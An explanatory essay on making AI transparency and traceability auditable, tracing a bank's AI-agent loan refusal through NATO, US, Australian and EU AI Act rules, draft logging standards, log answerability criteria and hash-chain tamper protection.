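# Defining "transparent" and "understandable" as auditable standards for AI traceability

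## What the rules ask for and what an audit needs

Governments, armed forces and standards bodies now require artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be traceable, transparent and understandable. These terms appear in NATO's and the Pentagon's principles for military AI, in instructions to civilian agencies and in the European Union's AI Act. Their common purpose is to let an outsider find out what a system did and who was responsible for it when it does harm or somebody disputes its output.

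An auditor checks whether a system has these properties. ISO 19011, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guidelines for auditing management systems, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the audit criteria are met. An audit criterion is the stated requirement against which the auditor compares the evidence. Without one, the auditor can't reach a result, however much evidence they collect. If a rule requires a bank to keep a dated entry for every loan its software refuses, an auditor can pick twenty refusals and check that each has an entry. If the rule requires only that the software be "appropriately understandable", two competent auditors can reach opposite results from the same evidence without either making a mistake.

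Usable audit criteria take time to develop. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) draw on the accounting scholar Michael Power's idea that auditing is "an active process of making things auditable", in which auditors and the organisations they examine negotiate what will count as knowledge. According to Verma and colleagues, AI auditors mostly lack the standard tools, metrics and training that financial auditors have.

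### The terms, and a refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan. The bank uses an AI agent built by a software company. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps and calls other software along the way. This one retrieves the applicant's credit file, calls a language model to pick out the facts relevant to the loan, and then calls a scoring tool to turn those facts into a number. The number is low, so the agent proposes refusing the loan. A clerk signs the proposal, and the applicant gets a letter.

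A log is a set of dated entries that record events in an AI system. Here it might have one entry for the retrieval of the file, one for each call and one for the signature. An audit trail is broader and consists of the logs and documents that let an outsider follow what a system did, who changed it and who approved it. If the software company updated the scoring tool a week before the refusal, the update and the bank's approval of it belong in the trail, even though neither happened while the agent was handling the loan. A good trail provides traceability, which is the ability to follow the system's history and reconstruct how it was working at a given time.

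Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity of an AI system to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. For agents, the term has taken on a stricter meaning. Authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards, because its long chain of actions can be hard to piece together from the outcome. The log must therefore cover the inputs, each tool call with its parameters, the outputs and their consequences. Ideally, it also records how the agent divided up its task, which plans it rejected and how the retrieved information affected its choice. In the loan case, the software company would have to build this logging into the agent, and the bank would have to configure it and protect the entries from tampering.

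A system is transparent when specified information about it is available to a specified audience. Information is understandable when a specified reader can use it correctly for a specified task. Verma and colleagues use "explainability" to mean making a system's technical and decision-making processes visible and understandable to humans.

The loan example shows why these notions should be kept separate, though people often confuse them. If the bank keeps a perfect log but shows it to nobody outside, the agent is traceable but not transparent to the applicant. If the bank instead publishes the scoring tool's source code, it discloses a great deal, but the applicant cannot read code and does not understand the decision any better. If the letter tells her plainly that her debts are too high for her income, she understands the explanation, but without a record of the agent's steps, nobody can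 check whether her debts affected the decision.

Verma and colleagues also hold that a system can be auditable whether or not it is inherently transparent or explainable. One of their examples, the audit of COMPAS, partly supports this. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica compared its scores with defendants' later arrests and reported racial bias, without seeing the formula. That method can find a pattern across thousands of people, but it could not explain why one defendant got her score. To explain that, an auditor needs a record of the individual case.

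### Four wordings

Governments have written these properties into their rules in rather different words. NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. Under one of them, "Explainability and Traceability", they commit to applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through "review methodologies, sources, and procedures", with verification, assessment and validation at NATO or national level.

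The American wording is a year older than NATO's and looks like the model for it. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, a Department of Defense press release of February 2020, sets out five principles. It defines "traceable" to mean that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operational methods, "including with transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". If NATO's drafters started from this text, they dropped the reference to relevant personnel and the word "auditable".

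The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, wrote "technical experts" in its 2019 draft of the principle, which the department later changed to "relevant personnel". The change probably widened the principle to cover commanders and operators, who need that understanding more than engineers do. It also made the principle harder to check, because an auditor can identify a system's technical experts from their job descriptions but has to ask somebody else who the relevant personnel are.

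Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, covers federal agencies' use of AI outside defence and national security. Agencies must ensure that the operations and outcomes of their AI applications are sufficiently understandable by subject matter experts, users and others, as appropriate. Under a separate principle, the design, development, acquisition and use of AI, along with the relevant inputs and outputs of particular applications, should be well documented and traceable, as appropriate and to the extent practicable.

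Australia has gone into the most detail. Criterion 9 in the Australian Government's *Statement 4*, part of its technical standard for AI in government, requires agencies to "provide end-to-end auditability", meaning "the ability to trace and inspect the decisions and processes" in a system's lifecycle. The statement lists what this may include, such as traceability from requirements through to operational impacts, independent auditors, and audit logs that record the system version and each modification, including who made it, why and under what authority.

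| Text | What people must be able to trace or understand | Qualifying words | Audience | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 2021 | The AI application | appropriately | None stated | None; verification left to NATO or its members |
| US Defense Department, 2020 | Technology, development processes, operational methods | appropriate, relevant | Relevant personnel | None |
| Executive Order 13960, 2020 | Operations and outcomes; inputs and outputs of particular applications | sufficiently, relevant, as appropriate, to the extent practicable | Subject matter experts, users and others | None |
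| Australia, Criterion 9 | Decisions and processes across the lifecycle | may include | Internal and external scrutineers | None, but a list of possible log contents |

The last column is empty for good reason, since the same principle has to cover a program that forecasts demand for spare parts and one that recognises targets, and no single threshold would suit both. The word "appropriate" lets somebody closer to the system set the threshold. This can work if they write down, before the audit, who has to understand what, and for which task. Every system would pass if its owner could decide after the fact what was appropriate.

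The second column matters at least as much as the qualifying words. The Defense Department's principle is about understanding a technology and its methods, so a unit with good manuals and training could satisfy it without keeping a record of any single output. The executive order and the Australian criterion do extend to particular inputs and outputs, and an auditor could already check several items on the Australian list, such as whether the log includes the name of the person who changed the system. But the list is optional, and one item on it is "enabling or disabling the capture of system inputs and outputs". If that item is read as a choice of settings, an agency could switch the capture off and still have configured its log as the standard suggests.

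### What has become of the principles

NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put its principles into practice. Under the terms of reference NATO published in October 2022, one of the board's key products is a certification standard for responsible AI, which "will be a process standard". A team can complete every step in such a standard and still deliver a system that its operators misread, so the certificate would be better evidence of the team's diligence than of the system's understandability. Project leads are also to assess their own adherence to the principles periodically. These self-assessments may be useful, but they are not audits because they lack the independence that ISO's definition requires. Member states can choose whether to use the board's tools.

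The board began drafting the standard on 7 February 2023 and planned to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a NATO headquarters briefing from May 2024, still described translating principles into standards and assessments as the board's task, and listed "Still a black box" among the main challenges of AI. When NATO revised its AI strategy that July, the outcomes it hoped for included "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes". Neither the briefing nor the revised strategy mentions a finished certification standard.

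In the United States, the 2020 principles remain in place, at least on paper, despite a change of direction. The January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, does not mention them, so it neither confirms nor repeals them. The strategy puts speed first and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In its passage on responsible AI, the Secretary wants models without ideological "tuning" and without usage policies that limit lawful military applications, and orders officials to bring existing AI guidance into line.

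Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" among the "blockers" that the strategy is meant to remove. The memorandum's own list of blockers differs and is more worrying for an auditor, because it includes certification as well as test and evaluation. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that does not come from statute. The principles come from a Secretary's memorandum, so the board could apparently waive a criterion that rests on them alone.

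Still, the ethical principles remain the official basis of the department's policy. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, treats "Responsible AI" as the approach that implements them. The Tradewind AI website offers project teams the department's Responsible AI Toolkit for checking their own work against the "DoW AI Ethical Principles". The 2020 press release is now in an online archive of historical material, but archiving it did not repeal the principles.

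Practice falls short of the principles. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. That month, according to GAO, the department counted 378 uses of AI. GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirement for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets, the priorities the department set in 2021 to put the principles into practice. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. Ten selected cases cannot give a rate for the whole department, but they do show that the criterion is missing from actual projects, since an auditor of any of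 the four without a matching requirement would find no project requirement through which to apply the principles.

The evidence on whether Executive Order 13960 is still in force is older. Verma and colleagues suspected that rules on auditability might be rescinded under Executive Order 14179, which President Trump issued in January 2025 to remove barriers to American AI. But a later Department of Defense instruction on public affairs, also from 2025, directs staff to use AI in accordance with both orders, so the department regarded the older one as still in force at that time.

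### What people would ask about the refusal

The people who might look into the refused loan want to know different things.

- The applicant: Was the credit file really hers, and was it up to date? Which facts in it counted against her? Would a smaller loan, or one debt fewer, have changed the result? Did the clerk consider her case or merely sign?
- The bank's auditor: Which versions of the agent, the language model and the scoring tool were running that day? Who last changed them, and who approved the change? Did the refusal follow the bank's lending policy? Did the clerk have authority to sign, and what was on the screen at the time?
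- The regulator: Does the system refuse similar applicants at similar rates, whatever their sex or origin? Can the bank produce the same record for any refusal the regulator picks, or only for this one? Could anyone have altered the entries? If a step went wrong, does the fault lie with the software company or the bank?

None of the four texts binds a private bank, though in the European Union the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems cover credit scoring. If the bank voluntarily adopted either military wording, it could meet the principle by training its clerks, describing the scoring method in a manual and declaring the resulting understanding appropriate. The auditor would still not know which version of the scoring tool had produced the score. The executive order's wording on inputs and outputs would require the bank to keep the credit file and the score, but only if the bank found it practicable.

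The Australian list matches the auditor's questions about versions, changes and approvals almost exactly. It helps the applicant much less, because nobody can check that the file was hers unless the bank had left input capture on. Her question about the clerk is even harder to answer, because no log entry could prove that the clerk thought about the proposal. A dated signature proves only that the clerk signed, and a record of how long the proposal was open on the screen could prove only that there was time to read it.

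## Traceability in the EU AI Act and its draft standards

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, goes further than the military and civilian principles because it will place legal duties on both companies in the loan case. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness (point 5(b)). The software company is the provider, the body that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. The bank is the deployer, the body that uses the system.

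The Act's drafters don't seem to have had agents in mind. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, searched the rules on documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems and found no mention of agents or orchestration. The word "traceability" appears once in those rules, in Article 12, and the Act never defines it. On Mahale's reading, a chain of tools and models that together produce one decision is a single AI system with a single provider, so the Act's record-keeping requirements apply to the loan agent as a whole and not to each step.

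### What providers must log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act first requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. An auditor can test this by running ten loan applications through the agent and checking that log entries appear without manual input. But a system that recorded only its own start-up and shutdown would arguably pass the same test, so most of the article's substance is in its second paragraph.

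Under Article 12(2), the level of traceability has to be appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and the log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- Spotting risks and substantial modifications. A substantial modification is a change that the provider's original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Last week's update to the scoring tool might be one. Nobody can judge that without knowing that the update happened, so it should leave an entry either way.
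- Post-market monitoring, in which the provider follows the system's performance after selling it. Monthly totals of approvals, refusals and defaults might be enough for this.
- Monitoring by the deployer. The bank has to watch how the agent operates, and it needs entries that its own staff can use.

Mahale argues that these purposes limit what the duty requires. All of them concern the system as a whole, so a provider could log enough to serve every one and still not know which retrieval, tool call or model step settled a disputed case. Mahale seems right about what the list requires, but a regulator could argue that the word "appropriate" requires more. The loan agent's purpose is to assess one applicant at a time, and a level of traceability appropriate to that purpose could well let an auditor follow each assessment. The software company would reply that the list of purposes already defines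 the level, and the Article doesn't settle which reading is right.

Only Article 12(3) sets minimum content for logs, and it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists the four required items: the start and end of each session, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor could easily turn these into a checklist. The list is incomplete even for face recognition, since it omits the version of the matching software and any input that produced no match. A similar list for credit scoring would still require the bank to record which credit database the agent consulted, what it retrieved and which clerk signed, but the Act has no such list for credit scoring or any other use in Annex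 III.

### Ten years for the description, six months for the log

Several other articles determine who keeps the records and who can see them.

| Article | Duty | Who bears it | Period or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, with Annex IV | Write technical documentation | Provider | Ten years, under Article 18 |
| 13 | Supply instructions for use, including, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs | Provider | On supplying the system |
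| 19 | Keep the logs under its control | Provider | At least six months |
| 26(6) | Keep the logs under its control | Deployer | At least six months |
| 21(2) | Give a competent authority access to the logs under its control | Provider | On a reasoned request |
| 73(6) | Investigate a serious incident and its causes | Provider | After reporting the incident |

The technical documentation has to explain how the software components "build on or feed into each other". For the loan agent, this would be a diagram in which the credit file goes to the language model, the model's list of facts goes to the scoring tool, and the score goes to the clerk. The diagram is the same for every application, so only the log can show what passed between the components on the day of the refusal. Mahale points out that the provider must keep the diagram twenty times as long as the log.

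Suppose the woman discovers after eight months that the credit agency had mixed up her file with somebody else's. The software company could still produce the diagram, but it might have deleted its log entries without breaking the six-month rule. Six months is a minimum, and Article 19 also requires a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, so a regulator could argue that lending calls for longer. The bank's own copy may survive because Article 26(6) requires financial institutions to keep their logs with the records they hold under financial services law. Those rules often set longer periods, but they weren't written to help find the cause of an agent's output.

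The phrase "under their control" creates another gap. If the language model runs on a third company's servers, that company may hold the only full record of the call. The software company would have an entry showing that it sent a request and received a reply, the bank would have the clerk's signature, and nobody would be required to combine these records.

A regulator who requests logs under Article 21(2) gets whatever the provider chose to record. Source code is harder to obtain, because market surveillance authorities can demand it only after they have exhausted the documentation and data or found them insufficient. Article 73(6) comes closest to requiring an inquiry into causes. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This preserves the system as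 evidence but doesn't require any record of what the system did. A refused loan would rarely qualify as a serious incident unless the refusal broke a law protecting fundamental rights, such as a ban on discrimination.

### A circular delegation

European legislators often leave technical detail to harmonised standards. Once such a European standard is cited in the Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. A software company would therefore expect the standard to specify what to log.

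The Act leaves the content of logs to the standard, but Mahale found that the European Commission's request for the standard refers back to the Act. The Commission ordered the standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, through standardisation request M/613. The request's specification for record-keeping is 32 words long and requires the two bodies to write specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12". The Commission could have been more specific in June 2025, when it replaced an earlier request, written while the Act was still a proposal, with the current one.

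The argument holds for the binding texts, but "circular" overstates it. Any request that leaves the details to engineers looks empty when read without their work, and M/613 uses the same wording for several other subjects. The requirement would be circular only if the engineers also added nothing. Mahale, who had not read the draft standard, concedes this.

### What the European draft adds

CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), numbered prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026. This first part covers logging, and a companion, prEN 18229-2, covers transparency. The published preview defines traceability, which the Act left undefined. For the purposes of Article 12, it means the ability to reconstruct, from automatically generated logs, "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if it allows a competent authority or the provider to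 verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

This definition improves on "appropriately understandable" because it specifies who the account is for and what they should be able to find out. It also requires log entries to identify the version that was running, directly or through something that leads to it, since otherwise nobody can verify that it was the right one. An auditor could pick twenty refusals, ask which version of the scoring tool produced each score, and compare the answers with the technical documentation. A provider who could not answer would not meet the definition.

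Because the provider writes the intended purpose, the test of intended purpose is stricter for providers that describe it precisely. If the software company's instructions limit the agent to consumer loans of up to €50,000 for residents of one country, the log has to record the type of loan, the amount and the country of residence. If the instructions describe the purpose only as "supporting lending decisions", almost any log entry would be enough.

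"Sufficient" also leaves open what unit the account must cover. One auditor might accept a daily entry with the version number and the types of loan handled, since that shows how the system was functioning. Another might insist on being able to reconstruct each application. Both readings fit the definition, which also doesn't specify how many gaps a log can have before the account is insufficient. The definition doesn't help the applicant much either. She isn't among the account's readers, and it doesn't have to answer her main question, which is what facts counted against her. The account could show that the system ran the right version for the right purpose without showing that it refused her because of an error in her file.

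The definition refers only to logs that the system generates automatically. The bank's approval of last week's update was probably recorded in an email or the minutes of a meeting. That record belongs in the audit trail, but an auditor who relied only on this definition wouldn't look for it.

CEN's draft also ties traceability to harm. The provider must decide what level of traceability is appropriate to the system's purpose, then check the hazardous situations it has identified against a table of traceability levels. Under the table's first row, if irreversible harm is possible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For some systems, that would mean keeping them well beyond six months.

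It is hard to say how this applies to loans. A refusal looks reversible because the bank can reconsider, but it no longer is if the woman loses a house to another buyer in the meantime. The draft's definition of harm includes economic interference with fundamental rights, even when the victim doesn't know about it, so discrimination that no applicant notices would count. If the provider classed such harm as irreversible, the retention period would have no obvious end and could conflict with data protection law, which limits how long companies may store personal data. If it classed the harm as reversible, the table's rule on longer retention wouldn't apply. An auditor can check that the provider made this classification and can read the reasons, but may have trouble showing that it was wrong.

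The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the same draft, includes a table summarising the events to log. The clauses around it follow Article 12 closely, with one on potential substantial modifications, one on post-market monitoring and one on helping the deployer. According to CEN's introduction, these clauses set requirements for determining exactly which events a provider logs. The draft therefore adds to Article 12, but much of what it adds is a method that the provider applies to choose events.

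### The international draft behind it

CEN's draft, prEN 18229-1, relies on draft ISO/IEC 24970, which covers AI system logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard as supplying the technical foundation and the European one as fitting it to the AI Act. Because prEN 18229-1 lists ISO/IEC 24970 among its normative references, a provider would also have to meet some or all of the international standard.

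The version that ISO circulated for a vote in November 2025 begins by acknowledging that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. It then makes risk the main criterion by which the provider decides which events to detect, which of those are relevant and which relevant ones to log.

Clause 7 of the draft sorts the occurrences that should trigger an entry into three groups. Operation includes software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, and user requests and their outcomes. Automated monitoring covers unwanted bias, inputs from outside the system's domain, and model drift, the gradual change in a model's behaviour or performance. Human oversight covers interventions by people. The clerk's request to the agent and the proposed refusal would fit under user requests and outcomes, and the clerk's signature would probably fit under human oversight.

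In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a mere possibility, so an auditor has to read the verbs closely.

| Matter | What the provider must do | What the provider may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Consider risk when choosing them, and represent them accurately | Which events to log |
| Timestamps | Make them accurate and precise enough for the event | Whether to use them, which clause 6.2 only recommends |
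| Links between entries | Enable them where risk, purpose and technical feasibility all call for it | Whether all three conditions hold |
| Content of an entry | Record error details, error handling and some context, according to VDE | Whether to include input features and output values, which appear as possible components |
| Access | Set rules on who can read, write or delete logs, according to VDE | Whom to give permission |
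| Documentation | Explain and justify the criteria for choosing events, and specify what happens when logging fails | The criteria themselves |

In the loan example, the links between log entries matter most. An agent that handles hundreds of applications at once may log every retrieval, model call and score correctly, and an auditor may still be unable to tell which score belongs to which applicant. Giving all entries for an application the same case number would easily solve this. Under the draft, the software company has to provide such a link only if it is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. It would be hard to argue that a case number fails any of these conditions, but the company makes the first assessment.

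VDE's summary of the required fields suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of faults. It lists error codes, severity, failed operations, retries, fallback mechanisms, recovery steps, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These fields would help an engineer find out why the scoring tool crashed. They would help much less when the applicant disputes a refusal and every component worked as designed, because even an unjust refusal is not an error in this sense.

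The documentation duties are perhaps the most useful part for an auditor. The provider has to explain and justify in writing its criteria for treating an event as relevant and for logging it, the accuracy of its timestamps, and any limits that storage or privacy impose. An auditor can then compare the log with those criteria and fail a system if, for example, its provider promised to record every score and didn't. This would make a vague requirement testable, provided that the criteria existed before the audit, but it wouldn't protect anyone from criteria that were too weak.

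An earlier proposal, BSI's *AI system logging*, went further. This page from the British standards body, based on the draft Act of November 2022, envisaged a standard with defined log formats and machine-readable schemas, so that software could read any provider's logs in the same way. It has the same title as the international draft, which may well have developed from it. In the 2025 draft, the information model is an example in an annex, and VDE describes the logging component as having no fixed schema. A regulator who wanted to compare refusals at two banks would probably have to convert both sets of logs to a common format first.

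### Where the drafts stand

Neither document is a harmonised standard yet. The public enquiry on prEN 18229-1 ran from 28 May to 20 August 2026, and CEN's catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the forecast publication date. Comments from the enquiry may change the text, including the definition of traceability.

ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. Smith reported in June 2026 that it had reached the final draft stage, so its wording may already differ from the 2025 version. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed both logging standards as under development. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. The European edition is forecast for 14 June 2027.

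Unless the Commission extends it, M/613 will expire on 28 February 2027, before either forecast date. A published standard gives no presumption of compliance until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and Mahale found none cited there under the Act.

### When the duties begin

The logging duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days before that date, postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The new date for systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, is 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Articles 11, 12, 13, 18, 19, 21 and 26, which contain nearly every duty to keep or hand over a record. In the recitals, legislators attribute the postponement to delayed standards and the late establishment of national authorities.

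Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person subject to a decision made with a high-risk system's output a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. "Clear and meaningful" concerns whether the explanation can be understood, but even a generous reading of the phrase wouldn't extend the right to an explanation of how the system produced its output.

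According to Mahale, the Article 86 right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, so for sixteen months people can demand an explanation while nobody has to keep the record that might support one. The dates seem to support this. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates, gives 2 August 2026 as the general application date, and none of the exceptions covers Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) also describes the postponement as limited to Chapter III.

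However, Article 86 concerns high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and Article 6(2), which classifies these systems as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. On a strict reading, no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so the right in Article 86 covers no systems before then, even if the article itself applies.

A decent reply is that Article 86 identifies its systems by pointing to Annex III, which lists credit scoring and which legislators did not postpone. The reason for the delay also doesn't apply to the right to an explanation, since a bank can explain its decision without a technical standard. If legislators had wanted to suspend the right, they could have added it to the list of exceptions, but they didn't. If classification were the only obstacle, the right would have a fair chance of applying despite the delay.

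Article 111(2), which the European Union amended at the same time, is a greater obstacle. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the Chapter III date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system undergoes significant design changes from that date on. For an Annex III system, the date is most naturally read as 2 December 2027. Every system that a bank uses today is in service before then, and none can yet have undergone a change after it. Taken literally, Article 111(2) exempts all of them from Article 86 for now, whether or not they count as high-risk.

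The exemption probably means that the right to an explanation, though formally in application, has no practical effect yet on private lenders. Recital 39 of the amending regulation gives some support for a narrower reading, since it describes the exemption as time for providers and refers to certification and unchanged designs, which have little to do with a bank explaining a refusal. But recitals can't override the operative text, and the same paragraph of Article 111 sets a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for "providers and deployers" of systems intended for public authorities, so its drafters evidently had deployers in mind. The same reasoning casts doubt on Mahale's view that Article 73(6) already obliges providers of high-risk systems to investigate serious incidents.

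The exemption may also last well beyond 2027. Recital 39 extends it to further units of the same type and model, so the software company could sell the same agent to another bank in 2029 without logging duties, as long as its design stayed the same. Agents seldom stay the same for long, however, and replacing the language model might well count as a significant change, which Recital 177 of the original Act equates with a substantial modification. To prove this, a regulator would need a history of the system's changes, which Article 12 would not yet have required the company to record.

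### The refused loan

If the bank refuses the woman in December 2026, the AI Act gives her very little. The Act does not require the software company to have logged anything, and the bank can cite Article 111(2) in response to a request for an explanation under Article 86. Other law may help her more. Article 86 applies only where Union law does not already provide for such an explanation, and her rights under the General Data Protection Regulation don't depend on when the Act's provisions take effect.

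Suppose instead that the software company first markets the agent in 2028 and follows both standards, and that the standards' wording has not changed. The bank's auditor would then be in a much stronger position. The log should identify the version of the scoring tool, because no account would be sufficient without it. It should also record the update from the week before as a potential substantial modification. It may not name the manager who approved the update, since the agent does not record approvals by itself. The clerk's signature should have its own entry if the company treats human decisions as relevant events.

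The answers to the applicant's questions depend far more on what the company chose to log. Checking whether the credit file was hers requires the contents of the file as the agent retrieved it, but input data is only a possible component of a log entry. Finding out which facts counted against her also requires the list that the language model passed to the scoring tool. The company could leave both out to protect her privacy, explain this in its documentation and still conform to the international draft. Mahale has proposed a specification for more detailed records, but neither the Act nor M/613 requires anyone to adopt it.

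By then, her right under Article 86 would apply. The bank would have to tell her that an agent proposed the refusal and a clerk signed it, and give the main element of the decision, such as the size of her debts. The Article doesn't require the bank to check that explanation against the log before sending it.

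## When a log can serve as evidence

Even if the bank did check its explanation against the log, the check would be only as reliable as the log. A log has answerability for a finding if someone can use it to determine whether the finding is true. It has integrity if nobody has changed or removed entries since the system wrote them. It is complete if every event that should have an entry has one.

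Each of these properties can fail on its own. Suppose the loan agent's log records that the agent retrieved "a credit file" at 10:02, without a file number. Nobody has altered the entry and no retrieval is missing, but an auditor can't tell from the log whether the file was the applicant's. A file number might show whose file it was, unless somebody at the bank has since edited the number. A detailed, well-protected log would still mislead an auditor if the agent had retrieved a second file and recorded only one.

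### What a record must contain

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, sets out a criterion for answerability. The argument has five steps:

1. A record answers a question only if some procedure, applied to the record alone, always gives the true answer.
2. The questions in scope are yes-or-no questions about particular events. They ask whether an event of a certain legal category stood in a certain relation to another event.
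3. The true answer therefore depends on both the category and the relation.
4. A bare log records that an action happened, when it happened and whether the system permitted it. The category and the relation can vary while these entries stay the same.
5. So no procedure can get the answer from a bare log. The record must carry a typing, which assigns events to the legal category, and it must carry the relation.

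The last step relies on a lemma proved in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026). If two possible histories leave identical records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

Janssen applies the criterion to four findings.

| Question | What a bare log shows | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The system sent something | The category of the data, and whether the channel crossed the boundary |
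| Was a human able to intervene? | The action ran | Who had authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Did the information barrier hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message derived from the file, and which side of the barrier each was on |
| Was delegated authority valid at the moment of use? | Somebody used it | When it began, what it covered, and whether anyone had revoked it |

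The information barrier is the most instructive of the four. One agent in a firm is allowed to read a deal room, which holds confidential information that could move share prices. Another is allowed to send messages to the firm's traders. There is a breach only if something from the deal room reached the traders, but a log of the two actions would be the same whether or not this happened. To show whether there was a breach, the record needs a link from the reading to the message, and labels for the confidential side and the trading side.

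Janssen concedes that such links are lost when information passes through a model's internal state, a summary that omits its origin, or a person who reads it on one screen and types it into another. That is a large exception for agents built on language models, which summarise constantly. In the loan case, the model condenses the credit file into a few facts, so the record of where each fact came from is likely to be weakest at the step the applicant cares about most.

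The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than it first seems. A log that stores the full text of a message has no legal label, but a lawyer can read the message and see that it contains protected data. Janssen allows for this by accepting typing and relations in "functionally equivalent form". The criterion then comes close to requiring that a record contain whatever the answer depends on, which is true almost by definition. Janssen lists triviality among the objections to the criterion.

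It is still useful as a checklist, because an auditor has to name the necessary facts before opening the log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for machine-checkable policies. If the log format leaves out one field that a policy depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the system complied, no matter how many events were recorded. A log could therefore meet the recording duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act without settling the disputed question.

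Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient. A record can contain both the typing and the relation and still be false or selective. The criterion also excludes fairness, robustness, non-discrimination, explainability and transparency, which Janssen treats as evaluative or statistical properties of many behaviours. It therefore does not cover the regulator's question about whether the bank refuses similar applicants at similar rates. Excluding transparency is more doubtful, because whether the bank sent this applicant its reasons is a yes-or-no fact about one letter.

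Janssen has planned an experiment in which three panels of practitioners, such as auditors and data protection specialists, would answer the four questions about the same cases. The first panel would get a bare log, the second the log plus a graph of what derived from what, and the third a record with both relations and legal types. Panelists could answer "cannot determine". If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, Janssen would regard the criterion as false or trivial. The July 2026 version reports no results, because recruitment had not begun, and none seem to have appeared since.

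### How a hash chain protects a log

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same data always produces the same hash, and a small change produces a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the rule for one such chain:

h(i) = SHA-256( h(i−1) ‖ e(i) )

Here e(i) is entry i in a standard format, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0).

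In a toy version of the loan log, each entry is a two-digit number. Writing the previous hash in front of the entry and dividing the resulting number by 97 leaves a remainder, which is the entry's hash. The first entry uses 10 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash and content joined | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieves the credit file | 14 | 1014 | 44 |
| Model lists the relevant facts | 27 | 4427 | 62 |
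| Tool returns the score | 41 | 6241 | 33 |
| Agent proposes refusal | 52 | 3352 | 54 |
| Clerk signs | 68 | 5468 | 36 |

Suppose somebody at the bank later changes the score from 41 to 71. An auditor who recomputes the third hash gets 63, but the log has 33. If the forger corrects that hash too, the fourth one no longer fits. Deleting the score also breaks the chain, because 62 joined to 52 gives 44 and the log has 54. (With only 97 possible hashes, a forger might get away with it by luck. SHA-256 has 2^256.)

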